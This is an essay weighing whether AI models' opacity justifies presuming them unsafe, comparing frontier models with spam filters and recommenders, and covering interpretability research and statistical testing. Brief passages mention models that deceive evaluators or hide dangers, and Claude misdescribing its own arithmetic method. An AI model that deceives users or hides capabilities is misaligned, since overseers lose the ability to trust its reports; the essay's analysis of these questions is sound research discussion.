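# Does the opacity of AI models justify presuming them unsafe, when spam filters are opaque too?

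## The argument from opacity and the objection to it

An AI system is opaque when nobody, not even an expert with full access, can understand its inner workings well enough to tell what it will do. Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time, are opaque in this sense. Some advocates of strict regulation argue that because nobody can look inside such a model and tell whether it is dangerous, the law should presume that it is and require its developer to show otherwise before building or releasing it. Critics answer that spam filters are also opaque, as are recommender systems, the programs that rank posts, videos or products for each user. These critics conclude that the argument is flawed because it would also justify presuming spam filters unsafe, which hardly anyone wants to do.

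### How training produces opacity

A programmer can write a spam filter by hand as a set of rules, such as one that sends any message from a listed address to the junk folder. A colleague can read that rule and predict what the filter will do with a future message. Instead of writing such rules, developers of modern AI set up a neural network, a large mesh of simple arithmetic units in which every connection has a numerical weight, and start the weights at more or less random values. To make a language model, a training program then gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these steps, the predictions are good. Trained spam filters are made in much the same way, except that they learn to predict whether people marked a message as junk.

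*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, observes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Training produces a list of billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule on its own. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives the example of a weight of 0.95423 from unit 3478241 to unit 985635. Anyone can read that number, but no one can tell from it what the network will do. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each unit, or neuron, in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to serve many distinct functions.

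Researchers can recover some of the rules with effort. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network computes a rough total, another works out the last digit, and the two combine into 95, a method nobody programmed. When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one, so its explanation can't replace examining the network. Tracing even a prompt of a few tens of words took a few hours of human work and captured only a fraction of the computation.

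OpenAI instead trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero. In one model, the researchers found the complete mechanism that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The mechanism still worked after they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the mechanism. However, these models are much smaller than frontier models, and OpenAI could not explain large parts of them.

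Both results date from 2025. Barez and colleagues, whose survey runs to mid-2026, still describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow. The gap matters because it limits prediction. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as often difficult to predict, even for developers. Opacity comes in several kinds and degrees, but the argument depends on systems being opaque even to their developers.

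### What a burden of proof does

The party with the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses the case if that evidence falls short. Who bears the burden matters most when nobody knows the answer. United States law assigns it differently for drugs and dietary supplements. A drug's maker must prove it safe and effective before selling it. A supplement's maker can sell without approval, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must show that the product presents a significant or unreasonable risk before it can act. If the evidence about a drug and a supplement is equally thin, only the supplement can be sold. The European chemicals regulation, REACH, follows the stricter pattern. According to Cyprus's Ministry of Labour, it requires manufacturers, importers and users further down the supply chain to prove that their chemicals pose no hazard to health or the environment.

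Presuming AI models unsafe would put developers in the position of drug makers, barred from building or releasing a model until they have shown that its risks are acceptable. Such a rule has to specify both who must provide the evidence and how much is enough. Even if the developer bears the whole burden of proof, the standard could be low enough to meet with a modest set of test results or so high that no evidence could meet it.

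### The premises, and the same premises applied to a spam filter

The argument from opacity fits into three premises.

1. Nobody can inspect the model, that is, judge it from its inner workings.
2. If nobody can inspect a system, nobody knows it to be safe.
3. If nobody knows a system to be safe, the law should presume it unsafe.

Therefore the law should presume the model unsafe, until its developer shows otherwise.

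Premise 1 is a claim about the state of research, so further progress could make it false. Premise 2 is a claim about knowledge. It implies that behavioural testing (running a system on chosen inputs and checking the outputs) cannot show that the system is safe. Premise 3 is a policy choice, and people who accept the first two premises can still reject it. One participant in an online debate about pausing AI rejected it, arguing that imposing the same burden on every earlier technology would have stifled a great deal of innovation.

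None of the premises is about weapons, autonomy, or how many people a system could hurt, so a critic can apply them to a spam filter. Training produced the filter too, and its weights are also a list of numbers. If nobody can inspect it, then by premise 2 nobody knows it to be safe, and by premise 3 the law should keep it off the market until its maker has made a case for it. This objection also requires the parity claim, that spam filters and recommender systems are as opaque as frontier models. The same argument applies to a recommender system, but the spam filter is the better counterexample because many people already believe that social media feeds do harm, which makes the conclusion about recommender systems less shocking.

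Philosophers who make this kind of objection say that an argument "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something nobody accepts. The stock example is the eleventh-century exchange between Anselm and the monk Gaunilo in *In Behalf of the Fool*. Anselm had argued that God must exist because God is the being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and existing in reality is greater than existing in the mind alone. Gaunilo replied that the same steps would prove the existence of a lost island more excellent than all other lands, since any real country would surpass the island if it did not exist. Unless the two cases differ, at least one of Anselm's steps must be wrong, though the example doesn't identify which. Anselm answered that the cases do differ, because his reasoning applies only to God.

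In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi distinguishes three things a critic may mean by saying that an argument "proves too much": that a premise is false, that the premises give inconclusive support, or that the conclusion does not follow. The conclusion of the argument from opacity seems to follow, provided that "know" keeps one meaning throughout. Premise 2 is most convincing if knowing a system to be safe means having something like a proof from its inner workings. Premise 3 is most convincing if knowing means having good evidence of any sort, since few people would condemn a system with a long clean record just because no such proof exists. The argument is invalid if it switches between these meanings, and one of its premises is doubtful if it does not.

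Mizrahi's distinctions also affect how much the critic has to establish. To show that the argument has a false premise or a bad inference, the critic needs a parallel argument whose conclusion is obviously false, such as that a perfect island exists. Presuming spam filters unsafe strikes most people as a bad idea, but the conclusion that we should do so is not obviously false. The comparison is still enough to support the weaker objection that the argument's premises give its conclusion only inconclusive support.

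Fortune (2025) reported a similar objection from some AI experts, who dismiss the worry about black boxes because human minds are often inscrutable too, and people depend on one another all day. Applied to people, the argument from opacity would justify presuming every colleague and neighbour unsafe.

An advocate of the presumption can answer in four ways.

- Deny the parity claim. If experts can read a spam filter well enough to tell what it will do, premise 1 is true of frontier models and false of the filter. This was Anselm's kind of answer.
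- Deny premise 2 for ordinary systems. A spam filter does one narrow job millions of times over, and users notice many of its mistakes. Testing might give knowledge of safety there and fail to give it for a general-purpose model.
- Limit premise 3. Ignorance would then justify a presumption only where the possible harm is large, and a lost email is a small harm.
- Accept the conclusion for all machine learning. The maker of a spam filter would owe evidence too, though perhaps very little, and the supposed absurdity would be no absurdity. El-Mhamdi and co-authors have defended a position close to this one.

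Defenders of the argument can reply that spam filters are less opaque than AI models. This keeps all three premises, but the argument then depends on a technical fact that could change. If they reply instead that testing can show a spam filter to be safe, or that AI models could do more harm, they give up the claim that opacity alone justifies presuming a system unsafe.

### Whether anyone argues from opacity alone

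Few advocates of presuming AI models unsafe argue that opacity alone justifies the presumption. The comparison with spam filters is a good objection to that argument, but it doesn't address most of what these advocates have written.

Worden comes nearest to this argument, stating premises 1 and 2 without mentioning what the network is for. Worden argues that engineers trust a device because tests support a simple theory of how it works, and the theory covers cases that nobody tested. Passing tests is not enough by itself, since a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin could pass 120 tests and still get the next answer wrong. Worden thinks a large neural network is in the same position, because the only complete theory of it is the list of its weights, and the only way to use that theory is to run the network. Worden concludes that testing a large neural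 network never shows how it will behave in untested cases, and that such networks are therefore unsafe.

This goes too far as a claim about testing. If the 120 cases are a random sample of those the program will handle, then 120 successes rule out a failure rate above about 2.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, even if nobody understands how the program works. But such a sample cannot rule out rare failures or failures that an adversary searches for.

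Worden also does not draw the general conclusion. A neural network can be safe in a computer game whose players come to no harm, in research where a competent scientist checks the outputs, or in a taxi that drives better than people do and that nobody can sabotage. In such cases the safety argument rests on the whole system, including an outer control that can veto what the network does. A spam filter that can only move mail between two folders looks like another such case. As a remedy, Worden proposes engineering better outer controls, not a legal presumption.

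Other writers begin with opacity and soon turn to the stakes. An opinion piece in VentureBeat calls it horrifying that developers do not know why their networks do what they do, then immediately discusses the use of such networks in key business and government infrastructure. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urged policy makers not to accept black-box models without a serious attempt at interpretable ones. The paper's title limits the argument to high-stakes decisions, and its examples are criminal justice, loans and air-quality warnings.

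In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) turn the presumption into a regulatory proposal. Developers of high-risk AI would have to provide positive evidence that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. Opacity counts against a developer because they treat poor understanding of any part of a system as a source of risk. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had eroded seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights that ended safely. Feynman said those flights were no guarantee for the next one unless the erosion was "completely understood". The example supports Wasil and colleagues only in part, because Feynman had evidence of danger beyond poor understanding. The seals were already failing to perform as designed, and the shuttle carried a crew.

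Wasil and colleagues restrict the proposal to highly capable systems that present society-wide risks. They contrast it with the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also covers smaller models and lower-impact systems. Their rule does not cover spam filters, so they have already limited premise 3.

They do not make inspection the only route to a finding of safety either. A developer could bring three kinds of technical evidence:

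- Behavioural evidence concerns outputs. It grows stronger with the number and variety of the inputs and with deliberate attempts to make the model fail. In one kind of experiment a novice helps to train a model, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or merely learned to give answers that the novice would believe.
- Cognitive evidence concerns the model's internals. Developers might have to tell deceptive models from honest ones in cases where the outputs are identical, or predict how a model will act in new situations. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research of this kind had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.
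- Developmental evidence concerns the way the developer built the system, for example a training method that comes with a mathematical guarantee.

Evidence about the organisation's information security, safety culture and readiness for an emergency would also count. The figures given for the limits are only illustrations.

| Example limit | Risks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; other major threats to national security; widespread loss of human control over AI |
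| 1 in 10,000 | Misinformation that threatens democratic institutions or national security; widespread increases in discrimination |
| 1 in 1,000 | Unprecedented concentration of power; unexpected economic shock |

The figures have no time period, unlike the nuclear standard that Wasil and colleagues cite, which requires a reactor design to keep expected core damage below once in 10,000 years. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year is very different from the same limit over the life of a model. The row on misinformation and discrimination is also awkward, because critics blame recommender systems and hiring software for these harms, and the proposal leaves both out unless they are highly capable.

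*Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023), an earlier forum post arguing for the same shift, was less cautious about what would count as proof. It objected to a norm that some evaluators of language models seemed to follow, in which everyone treats a model as safe if an outside team looks for danger and finds none. The version on the author's own site, *Shifting the burden of proof*, gives three reasons for moving the burden to developers. First, the harm from the worst outcome, the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity, far outweighs the benefit of having safe AI some years sooner. Second, evaluators may miss some dangers, especially if a model has incentives to hide them. Third, developers have more money, expertise and access than independent auditors, much as drug companies do compared with the FDA.

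A spam filter's maker knows more about it than any auditor does, so the point about resources applies to spam filters too. The point about undetected dangers applies weakly, and the point about the fate of humanity does not apply. Akash mentions inspection only in a footnote, where he suggests that a full or nearly full understanding of a model's decision-making might be one criterion of safety, and acknowledges that nobody has concrete answers yet.

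One commenter argued that because nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, a burden of proof would most obviously be read as a ban on AI development, and asked whether any existing AI system could meet it. Such a rule makes sense, the commenter argued, when some types of model are already known to be safe and developers must show that theirs is one of them. The commenter expected loose enforcement to yield either a six-thousand-page document that only large companies could afford to produce, or a proof of something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur. A reply in the thread said that calling for a burden of proof is quite different from calling for a ban. Someone else preferred the term "burden of evidence" and guessed that in practice developers would report how much effort they had put into trying to provoke harmful outputs and that they had found no problems.

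On a strict reading of the three premises, the commenter is right. If inspection is the only way to know that a system is safe, and nobody can inspect it, then no developer can meet the burden of proof, and the clause "until its developer shows otherwise" has no effect. Wasil and colleagues avoid this by accepting evidence about outputs and training, which amounts to rejecting premise 2. Their limits may still be too strict for any frontier developer to meet, but that is a dispute about how much evidence is enough. Once test results count, the spam filter is a likely answer to the commenter's question about existing systems, because it has a long record of sorting mail and its worst mistakes usually do little harm.

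## Are spam filters and recommender systems as hard to inspect as frontier models?

Someone who wants to presume frontier models unsafe, but not spam filters, could argue that spam filters are easier to inspect. That depends on the filter, since some are little more than a table of words, while others use the same kind of neural network as a large language model.

### Opaque to whom?

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, gave an influential definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains an element as something like a step between input and output. It is relevant if X can cite it to explain another step or the final output. Opacity is therefore relative to a person. A program that scores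 loan applications may be opaque to the applicant but not to the engineer who wrote it.

The word "all" makes the definition very demanding. A program is opaque even to an engineer who understands every relevant step but one. By that standard nearly all large software is opaque to nearly everyone, so the parity claim is true but uninteresting. Premise 1 concerns a worse condition, in which no expert understands enough of the system to predict what it will do. Humphreys also defined essential opacity, in which X cannot come to know the relevant elements. Zednik takes "cannot" to refer to X's limited time, money and computing power, so better research tools could make fewer systems essentially opaque.

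In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how a machine-learning system reaches its results. Companies keep their systems secret, most people lack the training to read code, and some systems combine so many learned quantities that even a trained reader with full access cannot follow them. Only the third reason supports premise 1, because a developer's own staff can inspect a system that is only secret, and a hired expert can inspect one that only requires training to read.

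Cofone makes a similar division in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* and considers secrecy the most consequential source of opacity. The paper's main example is nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against a refusal of coverage won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. The company had both figures, and outsiders could have learned a lot from them without seeing the tool's weights. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce internal documents about the tool. A court can end secrecy this way, but it cannot obtain an explanation that the developers themselves don't have.

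*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow when users do not know how a system works but the institution that runs it could find out. It is standard when the experts do not know either, and deep when they could not find out even with their best efforts. Premise 1 requires only standard opacity, though deep opacity would make it permanently true.

### Access and understanding

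Some people argue that a neural network is a white box, because its developer can read every weight, record every intermediate value, and rerun the same computation with any part changed. No neuroscientist can do that with a brain. Developers do have this access, and research into the inner workings of networks depends on it. But Premise 1 is about understanding, which access doesn't guarantee. Zednik observes that developers typically have all the weights, yet are often the first to ask for an explanation.

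The weights explain so little partly because the effect of each one depends on the others. For example, a unit might add two signals and pass on the total only if it exceeds 1. When the second signal is 0, raising the first from 0.2 to 0.8 has no effect. When the second signal is 0.5, the same change raises the total from 0.7 to 1.3, and the unit switches on. Predicting the effect of a change in the first signal therefore requires knowing the second, and a unit in a large network may receive thousands of signals.

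Weights can also be the wrong thing to look at. Networks often learn abstract properties of their data, and Zednik notes that these do not map neatly onto individual weights. For example, a developer cannot find out whether a model can recognise sarcasm by looking for a single weight that represents it.

### A spam filter that an engineer can read

A naive Bayes filter, a simple kind of trained spam filter, learns one number for each word, which is how many times more likely the word is to appear in spam than in legitimate mail. To judge a message, it starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by the number for each word in the message. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent evidence, although words like "prize" and "winner" often appear together.

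Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the odds start at 1 to 1, and that a message contains two informative words. "Prize" is 50 times likelier in spam, and "agenda" is 10 times likelier in legitimate mail. Then:

odds of spam = 1 × 50 × 1/10 = 5

Odds of 5 to 1 are a probability of 5/6, or 83 per cent. An engineer can read directly how much each word changed the odds. "Prize" multiplied them by 50, "agenda" divided them by 10, and nothing else affected them.

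The engineer can also predict how the filter will treat messages that nobody has sent yet. Suppose it sends mail to the junk folder when the probability of spam is 50 per cent or more. A spammer who adds another word as innocent as "agenda" cuts the odds to 0.5 and the probability to 33 per cent, so the message gets through. The engineer can find this weakness in the table of words before anyone exploits it. A real table may have tens of thousands of entries, but its length is not much of an obstacle, because each word has the same effect in every message that contains it.

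A filter's weights need not resemble a person's reasons. Burrell examined a spam filter with a slightly different design that also gave each word a fixed weight. People recognise the Nigerian advance-fee scam as a genre with a familiar story and request. The filter ignored word order, so its weights did not represent the story. But they did determine exactly what the filter would do, which is enough to make premise 1 false for filters like these.

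### Neural spam filters

Gmail's filter is much harder to inspect. Google (2023) reported that its spam classifier uses a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It also reported rebuilding the stage that turns text into numbers. The new stage, RETVec, handles words that spammers have disguised, for example by swapping letters for lookalike characters or inserting invisible ones.

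RETVec (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each one's standard numerical code as 24 binary digits, or 384 digits in all. Anyone can follow this step, because people designed it. A small network with 230,000 parameters (weights and other learned numbers) then compresses the digits into 256 numbers. Its developers trained it on pairs of variants of the same word, so that the numbers for a misspelt "prize" end up close to those for the correct spelling.

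Naive Bayes has one number for "prize", with a fixed meaning, while RETVec has 256 unlabeled numbers for the word. A Transformer then combines these with the numbers for the rest of the message, so "prize" can count heavily in one email and hardly at all in another. An engineer can't look up the effect of adding "agenda" in a table and has to run the filter to find out.

Bursztein and colleagues looked inside RETVec to check that variants of a word lay close together, and found that they did. But they relied on behavioural testing for most of what they wanted to know. They compared RETVec's accuracy with that of rival methods on four sets of texts, then added more and more typing errors to see how fast the accuracy fell.

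According to Google, the switch improved spam detection by 38 per cent, cut the false-alarm rate by 19.4 per cent, and reduced the model's use of the company's specialised computing hardware by 83 per cent. Google did not publish the size of the Transformer, though RETVec allowed the company to shrink it. The model is presumably far smaller than a frontier model, but nothing in Google's account suggests that the company's engineers can predict the model's verdicts by inspecting it.

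### Recommender systems

In an online discussion, a former engineer who worked on music recommendations at a large technology company disputed that such systems are black boxes to the people who build them. The main recommender fed many hand-made signals, some of them the outputs of other trained models, into a small neural network. The network predicted several kinds of engagement, and a formula devised by data scientists turned these predictions into a score. The company worked hard to understand what went on inside the system. The engineer wrote that such systems are "practically transparent" by the standards of language models.

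This is good evidence about the input signals and the final formula, but weaker evidence about the network in between. The engineer also described testing every change on users at huge scale, where a 0.5 per cent rise in a secondary measure was a major win. Some of that testing would be necessary even with a fully readable model, because engineers still wouldn't know how users would react. But they would have less to test if they could work out in advance how a change would affect the rankings. As the one exception to the claim of transparency, the engineer said that the social side effects of maximising engagement, which critics of recommender systems worry about most, were hard to predict.

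Other accounts from industry suggest that named, hand-made signals do not make a system readable. *FORTE* (2026) describes how engineers find signals that a recommender can do without. They disturb one signal at a time, measure the effect, and repeat the experiments daily. Before removing anything, they confirm the results in trials on live traffic. Although each signal has a name and a known origin, the engineers learn its importance by experimenting on the model.

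News organisations do even less inspection. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine of them. None of the organisations explicitly reported using algorithms that explain a recommender's choices, although one interviewee guessed that the team's engineers did. Most debugging was manual and unsystematic. One team would pick a few users and check what the model gave them. At another organisation, editors objected when the recommender linked an article about arson attacks at a New York synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day. A member of a product team doubted that they had "a method to entirely capture all things that could go wrong". However, the interviewees mostly blamed this on a shortage of time, staff and good data systems, so the study is better evidence that these engineers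 do not inspect their recommenders than that they are unable to.

Even a small recommender without a neural network can be hard to read. In a method called matrix factorisation, training gives each user and each film a short list of numbers. To predict how much a user will like a film, the system multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. If the user has (2, 1) and the film has (3, −1), the prediction is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Rotating every list by a quarter turn gives the user (−1, 2) and the film (1, 3), and the prediction is still (−1) × 1 + 2 × 3 = 5.

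A recommender can represent each user and film as a list of numbers. Rotating all the lists together leaves every prediction unchanged, so the first number in a list has no meaning of its own. Rotation preserves only relations between lists, such as which films lie close together. These learned representations "remain largely opaque", according to *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), and methods that explain single predictions typically do not reveal what the numbers mean. A system much smaller than a language model can therefore still have numbers that nobody can interpret individually.

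### X's feed and the growth of recommenders

The social network X has gone much further than the former engineer's employer in handing decisions to a trained network. In January 2026 it published the code for its "For You" feed. According to the code's documentation, as X (2026) updated it in May, the company has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules of thumb. A Transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model, takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares. It then predicts the probability of 15 actions that the user might take on a new post, and a simple formula combines the predictions:

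score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes and replies raise the score, while blocks, mutes and reports lower it. As an invented example, suppose a like has weight 1, a reply 10 and a block −50, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.001 for some post. The score is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.25. An engineer at X can see that the predicted reply raised the score most, but the code doesn't show why the Transformer gave this user a 0.02 probability of replying.

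Many hand-written rules still surround the Transformer. Ten filters remove posts before scoring, such as old ones and ones containing words the user has muted. Two more filters run after scoring, including one for spam and violent material. Another rule lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. Engineers can read all these rules, so they know much more about which posts cannot appear in a feed than about which of the rest will come first.

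Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, thinks X's new code reveals less than the old. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Wiedemann argues that earlier versions directly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. Any such preference would now be in the trained model, which has learned what attracts attention. Wiedemann also argues that the new feed favours right-wing content because anger attracts attention, but the published code isn't enough to confirm or refute this.

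Part of the difficulty is secrecy. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, found that the January release left out the weights in the scoring formula, the training data and the trained model. In May X added a miniature two-layer trained model that outsiders can run. If X published everything it withheld, outsiders would have what its engineers already have, which is complete access to a Transformer whose criteria nobody wrote down.

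Other large platforms are also building bigger networks. ByteDance's *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu et al., 2026) reports ranking models on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, with 7 billion parameters for advertising, 4 billion for e-commerce and 2 billion for live streaming, and up to 15 billion in offline experiments. These figures leave out the tables that store a list of numbers for each user and item, which hold most of the parameters in industrial ranking systems, according to Tencent's *TGR* (2026). Tencent's *RankUp* (2026) reports that the company's advertising models for Weixin grew from about 10 million to 100 million parameters and that each makes 32 kinds of prediction. Meta's largest model of its users, described in *LLaTTE* (2026), is a Transformer in the style of a language model.

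Unlike X, ByteDance still uses hand-made signals. Its e-commerce training data includes more than 500 distinct signals, some of which combine others. But Jiang and colleagues also found that as their models grew, they could remove many small specialised components earlier engineers had added, because the large network did the same work. The small network in the former engineer's account is therefore a poor guide to the largest current systems, some of which are as big as a small language model.

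Some work tries to make recommender systems easier to inspect. Meta's *CLEAR* (2026) adds a plain-language list of interests that users can read and edit, and users rated about 88.5 per cent of the displayed interests accurate. The list supplements the ranking models, so nobody can tell from it exactly what the feed will contain. When a user declared a new interest, Meta needed several special mechanisms to make matching posts appear the same day. Removing one of them, a reserved place near the top of the feed, cut the delivery of such posts by 11.1 percentage points.

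### What researchers can read in a frontier model

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to inspect both recommenders and frontier models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the first network's internal values as combinations of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) applied one to a Transformer that recommends items. The features were easier to interpret than the Transformer's own units, and adjusting them changed the recommendations. This is progress, but researchers are still a long way from predicting the recommender's choices.

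The results for frontier models are more numerous but still far from complete. In 2024 OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then a leading model. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's internal values with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The reconstruction had therefore missed information that mattered a great deal to GPT-4's abilities. Many of the features also had no clear interpretation.

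In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the steps Claude takes to add two numbers, instead of listing the components of the computation. They reported in the accompanying paper that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the prompts were short, the result is little evidence of what share of the model's behaviour anyone could explain over a long task.

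Understanding only part of a model is a particular problem for safety. Researchers can identify a mechanism for adding numbers without understanding the rest of the model, but to show that it has no mechanism for deceiving its users, they have to rule one out in every part they don't yet understand. Chris Olah, who leads this kind of research at Anthropic, has suggested that rare features may be the vast majority, and that finding those below some level of rarity may be impossible without major breakthroughs. One of these rare features could be dangerous even if the model behaves well on almost every occasion.

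Small models are easier to inspect than large ones, but less so than one might expect. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with about 120 million parameters, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their explanation involved 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Explaining this one behavior took a research project, even though the model is about the size of Tencent's advertising models and thousands of times smaller than the largest language models.

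How developers train a network also affects how readable it is. OpenAI's models with mostly zero weights, in which researchers found the mechanism for closing quotation marks, are small, but size alone does not explain their readability. For simple tasks, their mechanisms were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Making the sparse models larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability. Such models are very inefficient to train, so this is not yet a practical way to build a frontier model. But the results suggest that an engineer could make a neural spam filter more readable than Gmail's by using more computation or accepting lower accuracy.

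### Whether opacity is permanent, and whether it is a defect

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* that neural networks may never be perfectly explainable and that this is not a flaw. He compares a network to a market, which people create through their actions without anyone designing it. Training searches an enormous range of possibilities for whatever works, whether or not a person could follow the solution.

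Ball also draws on computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. Some systems have no shortcut for predicting their behavior, so even someone with complete information about them has to work through every step to find out what they will do. If neural networks are like this, even perfect access won't let anyone fully understand them, and forcing a network to be understandable would probably make it less capable. Ball concludes that rules demanding perfect explainability are unlikely to age well, but expects good engineering to make models fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable.

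Ball predicts in Hyperdimensional that people will never fully explain any neural network, including networks much simpler than today's frontier models. If Ball is right, premise 1 will remain true, but the same reasoning also supports the parity claim. Someone who wants to presume frontier models unsafe cannot use this argument for premise 1 and then exempt Gmail's neural filter from it.

One reply is that safety does not require perfect prediction. Nobody can predict the path of every molecule in a boiler, but engineers know what pressure the boiler can withstand. OpenAI's quotation-mark mechanism is a modest example in a neural network, since someone who understands it can tell which mark the model will use without running the whole model. A network can have such shortcuts even if other parts of it are irreducible. It is still unknown whether the behaviour that matters most for safety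 has them.

A different reply is that opacity is a flaw because it can make failures harder to learn from. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026), which does not discuss Ball, contrasts language models with aircraft. After a crash, investigators recover the flight recorder, reassemble the wreckage and work backwards to the cause, so that engineers can prevent the next crash. When a language model contributes to a failure, investigators can trace the damage to its output, but they may not be able to tell with confidence which instructions or internal states produced it.

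Language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder, and Schliesser wonders whether one is possible at a reasonable cost. Developers could save every internal value from the moment of failure, but they wouldn't understand what the values meant. This difficulty in explaining failures is a good reason to regard opacity as a defect, even if it is permanent. The same reason applies to neural spam filters, though developers can correct many of a filter's mistakes by retraining it on the messages it got wrong, without knowing why.

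### Where the parity claim holds

Spam filters are not exactly as opaque as frontier models, but the objection to the argument from opacity doesn't require them to be. Premise 1 is that nobody can read the system well enough to tell what it will do, and this can be true of two systems even if one is far more complicated than the other. People can read a naive Bayes filter that well, but apparently not Gmail's Transformer or X's ranking model, since neither company describes a way to predict what its model will do by reading it. The former engineer's recommender is a mixed case because its signals and formula are readable, but its builders understood the small network between them partly through experiments.

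Frontier models are also harder to understand because it is less clear what they do and why. Zednik uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between asking what a system does and why, how it does it, and where in the machinery it happens. Only the last two questions are hard for a neural spam filter. The first is easy because the filter estimates whether a message is junk, which is what its developers trained it to do.

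A commenter on Schliesser's essay, who works in operations research, pointed out that language models are different. Developers train them to predict text and adjust them with further training, and users then ask them to solve problems of every kind. The commenter asked whether a model that gets a mathematical problem right is actually doing mathematics, and whether it does so every time. It can be hard to tell even what a frontier model is doing. This makes it more opaque than a spam filter, although the filter's weights are still hard to read.

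Mail providers could also go back to filtering with a table of words and accept more spam, whereas nobody knows how to build a readable system that does what a frontier model does. A ban on opaque systems would therefore hurt frontier developers much more than mail providers. But this difference doesn't rebut the claim that the spam filters now in use are just as opaque, because Gmail's filter is neural.

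The claim that spam filters and recommender systems are easier to inspect than frontier models therefore holds for the simplest spam filters, but for few of the systems that the largest platforms run. Anyone who wants to exempt Gmail's filter and still presume frontier models unsafe needs a reason other than opacity.

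## When testing can take the place of inspection

Testing may provide a reason to think a system is safe even when no one can inspect how it works. Premise 2 treats inspection as the only way to know that a system is safe, but a mail provider that can't read its spam filter can still count the filter's mistakes. Counting mistakes may not be enough to show that a frontier model is safe.

Behavioural testing can establish safety without inspection under four conditions:

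- The tests resemble real use. A system that rarely fails on one mix of inputs may fail often on another.
- The outputs are few and bounded. Testers can then tell a right output from a wrong one, and they know the worst that a wrong one can do.
- The tolerable failure rate is not tiny. Ruling out rare failures takes a great many trials.
- The system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

If all four hold, enough testing shows how often the system will fail, even if no one understands why it works.

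### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and a tester tries n inputs chosen independently and at random. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a run without a single failure would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely. At the borderline:

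(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The earlier figure of 2.5 per cent for 120 correct multiplications is 3/120.

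Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the reaction probably affects fewer than 1 patient in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from this that the drug doesn't cause the reaction. Readers also need to know how thoroughly the researchers looked for the reaction, how many patients they studied and for how long.

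A system can also pass with a few failures, but it then needs more trials. After one failure, the same kind of calculation gives a limit of about 4.7/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
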